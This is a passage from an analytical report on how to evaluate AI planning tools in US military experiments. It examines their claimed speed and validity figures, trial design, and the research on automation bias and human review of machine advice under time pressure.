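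In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the people did so badly partly because the organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside their normal training and gave them an hour under pressure. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved other domains, and one airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to work with unclassified approximations of the performance data they normally use. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, but people forgot or misremembered much of this when they needed it.

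The software was also new to the problems, but the best tool's developers had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. A headquarters would have to repeat that work whenever its data changed. It would be useful to know how the battle managers would have done with the same prepared data and a search box. Some of the gap between 97 and 48 per cent probably reflects better preparation and memory, which a staff could partly get from good reference cards.

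First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the machine's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Nguyen may have been using one of the weaker tools. If not, the graders must have accepted plans that still needed some correction, and the comparison should include the time needed to correct them.

Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing an executable plan. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the whole process by about 7 per cent.

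### Three tools in a row

MASH linked the three tasks, so that one company's list of possible actions went to a second company's matching tool and from there to a third company's planner. The Air Force's research laboratory built the software that passed data between them. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it completed five or six. By then the team also had a week's practice, and Sochia did not say whether the taskings were equally hard.

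Linking tools can compound their errors. If each of the three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right in only 73 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Judging the linked tools therefore requires a validity figure for the final plan, which MASH's organisers have not yet given. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the analysis was still under way and that initial trends showed a significant acceleration.

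*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes another DASH, held by the Air Force in July 2026. It included runs with and without the companies' software, and specialists studied the operators' workload. The laboratory's lead scientist for the trial said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention, but the article gives no figures for speed or validity.

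### The Thunderforge figure

Thunderforge is a Pentagon programme that uses AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own, to help plan operations across a whole region. The U.S. commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe are meant to use it first for campaign development, resource allocation and strategic assessment (DefenseScoop, 2025). Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific command was about to try Thunderforge in an annual exercise against a simulated enemy.

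*Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page from Scale AI, which supplies the system, offers an eBook and claims a 36 per cent cut in planning time. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, reports a narrower claim, which it attributes to Breaking Defense: independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. Neither names the testers or gives the number of teams, the task or the scoring method for quality. Both lead back to the same eBook, so they amount to one source. In July, Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) described such agents as already proven in American pilot systems but left the "operational evidence" to later papers. A buyer should ask for the test report before relying on the 36 per cent figure.

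Cutting mission analysis time by a given percentage saves much less than cutting all planning time by that percentage. Under the Army's guideline, mission analysis takes 30 per cent of planning time, so cutting it by 36 per cent saves 11 per cent of the total. The rescue staff, which had nine minutes for mission analysis, would save about three. "36 per cent faster" could also mean 36 per cent more work per hour, which would cut mission analysis time by only 26 per cent.

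*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) gives figures from a smaller test of the same task, the Army staff college experiment mentioned earlier. Fourteen students took about five hours to prepare a mission analysis brief by the usual method, or about 70 working hours in total. Two students with AI agents took two hours, or four working hours in total, and spent half of that time setting up the agents. Weist, who teaches at the college, and Kepley, a student there, rated the machine-assisted brief 60 per cent equivalent to the fourteen students' brief, or 90 per cent excluding slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The machine-assisted brief also lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, because the agents' instructions had gaps.

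The two hours therefore exclude the work of finishing the brief. The rating measures equivalence to the staff's brief as if that brief were perfect, so the machine's problem statement could not score higher for being clearer than the students' version, as Weist and Kepley thought it was. There was also only one team on each side, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the particular students.

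### Choosing what to compare with

The order of the runs can distort a result. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* confirms that the DASH-1 staff did the run without AI before the run with it. The second run used a different scenario, so people could not reuse their answers, but they could still have become quicker at the work. Practice could explain part of a sevenfold gain, though it is unlikely to explain all of it.

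Teams get faster with practice, so the standary way to isolate the software's effect is a crossover, in which half the teams use the software only on the first scenario and half only on the second. Suppose the scenarios are equally hard, and practice and the software each save five minutes. Teams that start without the software finish the second scenario ten minutes faster than the first, while teams that start with it take the same time on both. Averaging the two differences gives the software's effect of five minutes.

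| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | Without software: 20 min | With software: 10 min |
| Team B | With software: 15 min | Without software: 15 min |

A trial with only Team A would suggest that the software saves ten minutes. Across both teams, the average is 17.5 minutes without the software and 12.5 with it, so the true saving is five minutes. The organisers should also swap the two scenarios between teams, in case one is easier. A crossover still has a weakness, because Team B may remember ideas from the software and use them later without it.

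If the headquarters already has a program that calculates drift and fuel, the trial should also compare the new software with staff using that program. Because the staff will keep working alongside any new software, the trial should measure people alone, software alone and the two together. The combined result can be better or worse than either alone, depending on how people handle the software's advice. DASH-1 measured people working with the software, while the 97 per cent in DASH-3 describes the machine's own recommendations.

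### The best tool and the people who mark it

DASH-3's headline result compares the best tool with what appears to be the average for people. Picking the best of several results overstates the winner's quality, as it did with the hundred simulated plans. If seven tools each wrote 30 independent plans, and every plan had an 80 per cent chance of being valid, the top score would be about 89 per cent on average by luck.

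Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in DASH-3 unless the number of plans was tiny. But the number of plans also affects how well the score predicts what a buyer will get. A score of 97 per cent could come from 29 valid plans out of 30, which is consistent with a true validity rate of about 83 to nearly 100 per cent. With 97 out of 100, the range would start at about 91 per cent. The simplest check is to run the winning tool again on new problems. The average score of all the tools is also worth publishing, because a buyer who cannot get the winner needs to know how well an ordinary product performs.

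Validity also depends on the graders. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who graded the DASH-3 plans, what rules they used or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. In MASH, the operators who used the software also evaluated it, with its developers sitting behind them. This helps find faults quickly, but people who have spent two weeks improving a tool are not ideal judges of whether it works.

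For a blind comparison, a clerk would put all the plans into one format, remove the names and shuffle them. The shared format helps hide which plans came from a machine, since those often have a recognisable layout or an unusually complete list of timings. At least two experts who had no part in the trial would grade each plan independently. The organisers should also publish how often the graders agreed. The planners who marked the mission analysis briefs in MA-Bench often disagreed, and if two experts disagree on a third of the plans, a five-point difference between tools is weak evidence that one is better.

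### Valid plans per minute

Counting options rewards software for writing a lot of them. A more useful measure is valid plans per minute, including the time spent checking them. An example based on the general's DASH-2 figures could assume that 70 per cent of plans are valid on both sides and that an officer checks each one in two minutes without error.

| Measure | Staff | Software | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
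| Plans written per minute | 0.19 | 75 | 400-fold |
| Valid plans per minute, after checking | 0.10 | 0.35 | 3.6-fold |
| Minutes until the first valid plan | 19 | 3 | 6-fold |

The gain is still large, but far below 400-fold. If each check takes five minutes, the gain in valid plans per minute falls to about twofold. The last row is probably the most relevant to the rescue staff, who can carry out only one plan.

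Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, and checking all 300 at two minutes each would take ten hours. The software ranked its solutions, so nobody would need to read them all. The validity of the first two or three therefore matters more than that of the whole list, and a tool that generates only three solutions but ranks a good one first is better than one that generates 300 and ranks a bad one first.

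### How bad the errors are

A validity score counts every invalid plan the same, even if some errors are harder to catch. Suppose two tools each produce 100 search-and-rescue plans. Ten of the first tool's plans are invalid, always because they give one drone two jobs at once, and a simple rule-checker rejects them. Only three of the second tool's plans are invalid, but each sends the rescue boat an hour late and looks fine. The second tool scores 97 per cent and the first 90, but the rescue staff should still prefer the first because the checker catches all its invalid plans.

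In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, three captains on a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division give some evidence of how serious AI tools' errors can be. The tools they used on a training exercise got unit names wrong, put lines on the map in reverse order and invented control measures, such as named boundaries, that were not in the original order. They also miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. The staff's section chiefs caught these errors before they reached the units. In the winter search, an hour's error would use up two thirds of the ninety minutes available before departure.

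The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains consider much faster than usual. They had no comparison group, and people wrote the courses of action by hand, so their experience is better evidence about drafting and checking than about machine planning. Their list of errors still shows what a grader should look for. A trial could report separately how many errors the software's own checks stopped, how many a reviewer caught and how many reached the final order.

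### Unfamiliar problems and missing data

DASH-3 tested people on unfamiliar problems, which was reasonable because such problems are common in war. It does not show whether the software would beat an experienced rescue coordinator at an ordinary search. A trial should include both routine and unusual problems and report the results separately, because a combined average depends on the mix. For example, a staff that is right on 90 per cent of routine problems and 48 per cent of unusual ones could have an overall score anywhere between those figures.

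The software should also be tested on unfamiliar problems, which its developers should not see until they have stopped changing the code. In the DASH trials, the developers sat with the operators and kept improving the tools, and in July 2026 they could see measurements from each run as it happened. This probably made the software better, but it also means that the later scores came from tools fitted to that setting, those operators and that data.

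Real data will be worse than test data. Mohan told DefenseScoop that the DASH-2 tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, which pointed to problems in how the Air Force organised its data. In DASH-3 the simulation could not fully handle weather, so people had to announce effects such as a closed airfield themselves. A headquarters could test for such problems by running the same search several times, leaving out one item each time, such as a drone's fuel level, or by supplying a position that is forty minutes old. A good tool would request the missing figure or mark the plan as uncertain. If it fills in a guess instead, the grader should record a failure even when the guess is right, because the next one may be wrong.

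### Three hundred trials without a failure

Ohlund said the organisers observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant AI output, in DASH-3. The more outputs the software produced, the more reassuring this is.

If a tool fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

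(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Thirty trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. A hundred trials without a failure show that it is below about 3 per cent, and about 300 are needed to show that it is below 1 per cent. If one trial fails, showing a rate below 1 per cent takes about 470 trials. The 95 per cent describes the reliability of the method, since a tool with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would still get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

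The trials have to be independent, and large numbers of machine plans usually are not. One company's 6,000 solutions in DASH-2 covered roughly 20 problems, so each problem had about 300 solutions that shared the same map, the same data and often the same idea. If none of the 6,000 had contained a certain error, treating them as independent trials would give an upper limit of 0.05 per cent on the rate of that error. The evidence is closer to 20 trials, which puts the limit nearer 15 per cent.

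Running 300 different problems with people would take 225 hours, or nearly six working weeks, at 45 minutes each, the length of a practice run in DASH-2. Software can run most of them overnight and check the arithmetic, such as fuel and distance, while experts grade a random sample for tactical sense. In the 3/n limit for tactical errors, n is then the size of that sample. If the experts read 60 plans and find no tactical errors, the limit is 5 per cent, however many plans the software checked.

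The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Three hundred searches in calm weather cannot show how often the tool fails in a storm. The count must also start again after each software update, because the old results came from a different program. A headquarters can easily rerun the old problems after an update, but it also needs new ones, because the developers may have tuned the program to the old ones by then.

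## Reviewing machine advice under time pressure

A tool that has passed every test will still be wrong sometimes, and the officer reviewing its advice has to notice when it is. The officer can make two errors: accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice. A single error does not show automation bias or algorithm aversion. If a tool is right 99 times in 100, an officer who always follows it will eventually accept wrong advice, but may still have no better policy. Measuring either tendency requires knowing how accurate the tool is.

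### Patriot and Vincennes

The standard examples of both errors come from two American air defence systems, the Army's ground-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis. They have very similar functions, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, can label them friendly, unknown or hostile, and can run with a human in the loop or on the loop.

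During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British accident summary, quoted in The Register (2004), this happened because the jet was mistaken for an Iraqi anti-radar missile. Another Patriot shot killed Nathan White, a pilot returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The two incidents killed three aircrew (Defense Science Board, 2005).

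The board found that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software mistook one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would raise about eight false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and an operator who believed every alarm would be wrong almost half the time.

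Requiring a person's approval did not prevent the errors. CSET notes that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic mode the default. Training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The board said the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and some batteries had poor communication links even to their own headquarters. The British summary adds that the crew was inexperienced and lacked equipment that could have helped it recognise the Tornado. An operator in that position had little to check the screen against. The system also did well at its main task, since none of the nine missiles caused damage.

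The crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite error in 1988, when it overrode Aegis's correct identification of the Iranian airliner. The board's remedy for Patriot was to give operators more control over the battery, but the *Vincennes* crew already had that kind of control. More control helps only if the operator has the time and information to do better than the machine.

### When review lowers the score

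Suppose the rescue software recommends one of two vehicles and is right 90 per cent of the time. The duty officer accepts 95 per cent of the right advice and rejects 40 per cent of the wrong advice. With only two vehicles, rejecting wrong advice means sending the right one, so:

share of right choices = r × a + (1 − r) × w

If the advice is right 90 per cent of the time, an officer who accepts 95 per cent of the right advice and rejects 40 per cent of the wrong advice will decide correctly in 89.5 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4). This is slightly worse than accepting everything, which would be correct in 90 per cent of cases.

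| Per 100 decisions | Advice right 90% of the time | Advice right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85.5 | 71.25 |
| Right advice rejected | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 | 15 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 4 | 10 |
| Right choices with review | 89.5 | 81.25 |
| Right choices if the officer accepts everything | 90 | 75 |

The same officer raises the share of correct choices by more than six percentage points when the software is right only 75 per cent of the time, because there are more mistakes to catch and less good advice to wrongly reject. The break-even point is 89 per cent, above which the reviews make the choices worse, even though the officer catches four mistakes in ten and hardly ever rejects good advice.

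The formula counts both errors equally, which is fair when each one sends the wrong vehicle. But if the advice is to attack a building, wrongly accepting it may kill people who were never a threat, while wrongly rejecting it may only cause a delay. At 90 per cent reliability, review prevents four wrong acceptances and causes 4.5 wrong rejections, so it is worth having if a wrong acceptance does at least 1.125 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. A lower overall score is therefore a poor reason to remove the reviewer from decisions such as whether to attack a building.

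Review is also less useful than the formula suggests when there are more than two options, because an officer who correctly rejects one of ten plans still has to find a good one among the other nine.

### Luggage, faces and vehicles

In laboratories, people with a machine's help often do worse than the machine alone. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, while others had advice from a program of high or low reliability. In one experiment, when the advice appeared before people inspected the image, the shorter time hurt their performance with or without the program. In another, when the advice appeared afterwards, the shorter time hurt only those who worked alone. Across both experiments, people with the program's help mostly did worse than the program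 would have done alone.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether both photographs were of the same person. Participants answered, saw a facial recognition system's answer, and could then change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. On average they scored 65.3 per cent alone and 78.9 per cent with its help, so they would have gained about another 13 percentage points by copying it every time.

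Participants changed their answers in 17.7 per cent of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds, compared with 14.8 per cent after ten. This was partly because hurried first answers were worse and so disagreed with the system more often. Time pressure did not significantly increase how often people accepted the system's mistakes. But the system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

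People switched to the system's answer in about 30 per cent of trials in which they had been guessing, but in under 7 per cent of those in which they had felt certain. These shares were nearly the same whether the system was right or wrong, so people seemed to know when they needed help but could not tell whether the advice was good.

The task closest to the winter search is in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and found the work harder. A later paper, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), reports that these participants noticed fewer of the program's errors.

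Less time can also improve the result. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and scored below it. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and matched or beat its score. This fits the arithmetic above, because hurried people have fewer chances to override good advice. With an unreliable aid, the same time pressure would let more mistakes through.

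### Cadets and officers

Most of those participants were civilians. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadet then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

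The cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. This error was possible only when the AI was wrong, and for those trials alone, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77 per cent during practice against the public's 52, but the difference in error rates remained after the model adjusted for this.

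The paper reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. Both figures are probably much too high. The researchers counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not change their answer, and they seem to have included people who were already right and saw that the AI agreed. They analysed 516 cadet trials, close to the roughly 524 easier trials in which the 236 cadets would have received AI advice whether or not they disagreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

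Salatino and colleagues studied harder choices with 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Participants played drone operators and had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. Some scenarios had a clear answer, while others required weighing a military gain or a danger to allied troops against likely harm to civilians. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios that clearly favoured attacking, 2 per cent of those that clearly favoured not attacking, and 60 per cent of the difficult ones. The researchers reported no effect of time pressure or AI advice on these choices, although a study of 36 people could have missed a modest effect.

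Participants also rated how responsible they felt for each decision, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 when participants had 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had four. Both differences are small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. The results do not show that feeling slightly less responsible changed anyone's choices. The effect could matter more over months of real work if officers who feel less responsible also stop checking the AI's advice, but the experiment was too short to test this.

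A follow-up, *Split-Second Decisions*, included some obviously wrong AI suggestions. Cadets and officers were more likely to make wrong and morally questionable choices when given these suggestions, but having less time did not make the effect worse. As in the earlier study, they felt less responsible when working with the AI, though their sense of responsibility seemed to recover when it gave bad advice. Perhaps people who notice an error remember that the decision is theirs. If so, that would be reassuring only about the errors they notice.

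Not all the difficult scenarios in the follow-up have an agreed answer. According to the *Split-Second Decisions* supplement, the researchers asked five officers whether they would attack in each of 55 difficult situations, and kept 15 in which at least one would. Disagreeing with the majority of the five officers is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than misidentifying an aircraft.

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was greatest when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants saw more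 detailed information. The team found no automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have too often assumed such bias without evidence, but cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compares. *Black Box Warfare* compares trust in a machine with trust in a person, which does not show how much trust either deserves. Suppose 60 per cent of strike recommendations are sound, whoever makes them. An officer who approves 90 per cent of the human recommendations and 80 per cent of the machine's would look averse to algorithms in this experiment, but would still be approving far more of the machine's recommendations than are sound. A finding of aversion therefore does not rule out the careless approvals in Gaza that +972's sources described.

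Errors also differ in how long they take to find. In the aircraft task, Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier pictures, where people could check the advice against a guide. In the vehicle task, the program might have left out rain on one route or added the wrong number to a travel time, and finding either error takes several steps. If an error is obvious, four seconds may be nearly as good as fifteen, which could explain why time pressure made no difference in *Split-Second Decisions*. If finding the error means redoing a calculation, losing half the time should matter more. The DASH trials suggest that machine plans will often contain errors that take longer to find, such as a sensor that does not suit the weather.

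People in experiments also expect mistakes. In one of the vehicle experiments, the advice was wrong a quarter of the time, and participants learned after every mission whether it had been right. A Patriot crew, by contrast, might complete hundreds of drills without seeing a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was consistently high than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

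The stakes also affect how carefully people review advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could pay a small penalty to check the advice with a calculator. When more money depended on a decision, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. But losing part of a payment is very different from fearing that an aircraft is about to attack the ship, and the *Vincennes* crew misidentified the aircraft even though they had every reason to be careful. A reader commenting beneath Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, raised a related doubt about *Black Box Warfare*, that people may behave differently when they know researchers are studying them.

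Laboratory studies also usually leave out the organisation. A survey of cadets working alone, for example, cannot measure the pressure an organisation puts on its operators. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with individual operators' judgement. The Army had made automatic operation Patriot's default, so an operator who hesitated went against both the guidance and the drills.

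A headquarters should therefore be wary of using an error rate from any of these experiments. It can measure its own by planting wrong advice, both obvious and subtle, in exercises and recording how much the staff accept. It also needs to record how much correct advice they reject, or they will learn to reject everything.

### Showing the reasons

The best evidence on transparency comes from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore et al., 2024). In this experiment, 131 students were each given 200 missions, with 25 seconds per mission. A program compared two vehicles on time, detectability and fuel, then recommended one. It was right 75 per cent of the time. For half the missions, the screen showed only how much weight the program gave each measure. For the other half, the screen also showed which vehicle the program rated better on each measure, how the program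 calculated each score and which conditions, such as rain, it took into account.

Among students who saw no confidence ratings, these reasons raised acceptance of right advice from 85 to 91 per cent but barely changed rejection of wrong advice, which went from 72 to 73 per cent. Overall scores under the formula were about 82 per cent without the reasons and 86.5 per cent with them. With the reasons, students also reached correct decisions about a second faster and found the work easier. The same group had scored 84 per cent in earlier practice missions without the program, so the advice may have been of little use without the reasons.

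The reasons therefore helped students recognise good advice more than they helped them catch mistakes. They made students more likely to agree with the program, which was useful because the program was usually right. If these acceptance and rejection rates held while the software improved, review would stop being useful once the software was 83 per cent reliable without the reasons, or 89 per cent reliable with them.

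When the program left out the rain, its chart had no rain symbol. A student had to notice what was missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong number. In another comment under Schneier's post, a reader makes the same objection to showing analysts a system's inputs, because they cannot tell what has been withheld. The rescue software could list the recorded conditions and mark each one as used or ignored. An officer would then see "rain: ignored" instead of having to notice the omission, but the list still could not include a condition that nobody had recorded.

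A machine's reasons take time to read. Tatasciore and Loft found that showing reasons improved decisions overall but did not cancel the harm of cutting the time from 25 seconds to 12. In the calculator experiment, showing reasons made people check less without making their decisions more accurate. Some apparently treated the reasons as a substitute for checking. For the rescue staff, a short reason that an officer can test against a chart is probably better than a full account of the calculation.

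### Showing confidence

About half of the 131 students also saw a confidence rating of "highly" or "somewhat" confident with the program's advice. They knew that these ratings meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence, and the advice was right that often. The ratings made no overall difference to accuracy, speed or trust. When the rating was "somewhat" confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and the effects cancelled out.

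| Program's confidence | Advice right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Score with review | Score if always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 91% | 64% | 88% | 90% |
| Some | 60% | 87% | 74% | 82% | 60% |

The last two columns, calculated from the formula, suggest that the students would have done better to use the ratings to decide which advice to review. Reviewing the highly confident advice slightly lowered the score, while reviewing the rest raised it by 22 percentage points. If the students had accepted all the highly confident advice and reviewed only the other half, their total score would have been about one point higher, with half the work. They could also have spent the time saved on the doubtful cases, where it might have helped more.

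This works only if the confidence ratings are accurate, and a program may give high ratings in conditions its designers never considered. It would also be a bad rule when one wrong acceptance would do great harm. A staff that adopted it for routine searches should still review a random sample of the high-confidence advice to check that about nine in ten pieces are right.

An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, which the vehicle paper discusses, found that confidence ratings did protect pilots from automation bias when they dealt with ice on an aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and some did. A rating is most useful when it separates good advice from bad that sharply. Few suppliers would sell a program whose low-confidence advice was wrong three times in four, so the vehicle experiment is probably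 the better guide.

### Answering before seeing the advice

The main argument for hiding the software's advice until the officer has picked a vehicle is that the officer then cannot approve the software's choice without first making their own. Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments support this, since the program made up for the shorter time only when participants saw its advice after giving their own answer.

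Answering first is only a partial remedy. Everyone in the face-matching experiment did so, and their final scores were still well below the system's. People who have committed to an answer may defend it too strongly, especially if they feel sure. The officer also needs enough time to form a view, which a drone crew with ten seconds does not have.

Hua and colleagues mention a way around the first problem. Earlier research found that using a statistical formula to combine a person's independent answer with the machine's can be more accurate than either alone, without asking the person to judge the advice. The rescue staff could treat the officer's guess about the raft's position as another report with its own typical error and combine it with the software's estimate. This requires a record of the accuracy of the officer's past guesses, and it fails if the officer has seen the software's map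 before guessing.

Answering first also leaves a useful record. If the headquarters logs both answers and later learns where the raft was, it can see how often the advice changed an officer's mind and whether the change helped. Without the first answer, an officer who agreed after careful thought looks the same in the log as one who clicked "accept" without thinking.

### Training

The West Point results give some support to training. The cadets followed less wrong advice than the public did. They also changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they heard that their adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when it was still under test, while the public barely distinguished between the two. But the experiment cannot show that training caused these differences, because the cadets already knew more about AI, took the survey three years after the public did, and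 may differ from other students in ways unrelated to their courses.

The type of training probably matters. Patriot crews had plenty of training, but by CSET's account it taught them to react quickly and trust the system without question. Drills in which the system is always right teach operators to accept its output. A better exercise would include friendly aircraft mislabelled as missiles and correct warnings that look implausible, so that crews practise both rejecting and accepting the system's output.

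Telling people to be careful seems to achieve little, since a reminder gives an officer no extra time and nothing new to check. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever participants' trust in a vehicle-selection program was inappropriate, they saw an on-screen message to take their time and check the display. The message did not make their decisions more accurate, although showing the program's reasons did help.

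Trainers can also measure whether people check. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had participants uncover each X-ray image with a mouse so they could record how much of it each participant had seen before deciding. A headquarters could log whether the duty officer opened the weather panel before approving a plan. The log would reveal reviews in which nobody looked at anything, but not whether an officer who opened the panel understood it.

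### How much one person can review

All these remedies depend on someone having time to review the options. Two of the DASH-2 tools produced roughly 300 options for each problem. Reviewing that many at 30 seconds each takes 150 minutes, an hour more than the rescue staff has before departure. If the software shows only its best three, the officer can spend three minutes on each and finish in nine minutes.

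Limiting the officer to three plans gives the software's ranking more influence, because the officer won't see a good plan ranked fourth. The three plans should therefore rely on different assumptions, and after the search somebody should read a sample of the plans the software left out. If these samples regularly include good plans, the ranking needs to be improved. Raising the limit would only partly help, since the officer would have less time for each plan.

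Continuous advice creates a queue when it arrives faster than people can review it. Suppose the drones' software flags a warm spot every 20 seconds and an officer needs 30 seconds to judge one. After an hour, the software has flagged 180 spots, the officer has judged 120, and 60 are waiting. A new spot will then wait half an hour, during which a raft drifting at two kilometres an hour moves a kilometre. If the officer speeds up to 20 seconds per spot, the queue stops growing, but each check gets a third less time. The software could instead list the spots most likely to be rafts first, or the headquarters could add another officer.

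A second officer can share the queue or review the same advice again. With the rates from the two-vehicle example, and advice that is right 90 per cent of the time, the value of a second review depends on who can overrule the software:

| Rule | Right choices per 100 | Wrong advice accepted per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 90 | 10 |
| One officer can reject | 89.5 | 6 |
| Either of two officers can reject | 87.6 | 3.6 |
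| Both officers must reject | 91.4 | 8.4 |

Requiring both officers to reject gives the best score, because two people seldom reject the same good advice by chance. Allowing either officer to reject alone lets through the fewest mistakes, so it suits decisions in which a wrong acceptance does the most harm. These figures hold only if the officers judge independently. Two people who read the same screen, or the same outdated record as in Minab, will often miss the same error, so the second review adds much less.

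Faster review may also cause harm even when every approval is correct. Shereshevsky notes that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. In his example, a human process might identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, and an AI system fifty in a day. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this could greatly increase destruction without any breach of the law. As one remedy, they consider limiting machine-assisted strikes that endanger civilians to high-value targets, which would also leave reviewers with fewer strikes to assess. Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, and it remains unclear whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such systems.

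## Letting unmanned vehicles decide for themselves

Adding a second officer or shortening the list of plans helps only if somebody can answer each request in time. Some vehicles have to act when nobody can answer, so the staff must decide beforehand what those vehicles may do on their own.

### When approval stops being possible

The rescue boat travels at 20 knots, or 37 kilometres an hour, and loses radio contact at 40 kilometres, about 65 minutes after leaving harbour. Without a relay drone, it is out of contact for the remaining 85 minutes of the trip and the whole two-hour search. The underwater vehicle loses its radio link as soon as it dives, because sea water absorbs radio waves. Sound travels through water but carries too little data for live video.

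Sometimes the link works but there is too little time for a remote operator to respond. Suppose the boat's camera picks out a floating container 100 metres ahead. The boat covers about ten metres a second and needs 60 metres to turn clear, which leaves about four seconds to decide. An officer ashore who needs six seconds to receive the picture, understand it and answer would respond too late.

When many drones send approval requests, the requests can also pile up, as the flagged warm spots did, until an officer cannot give them all enough attention.

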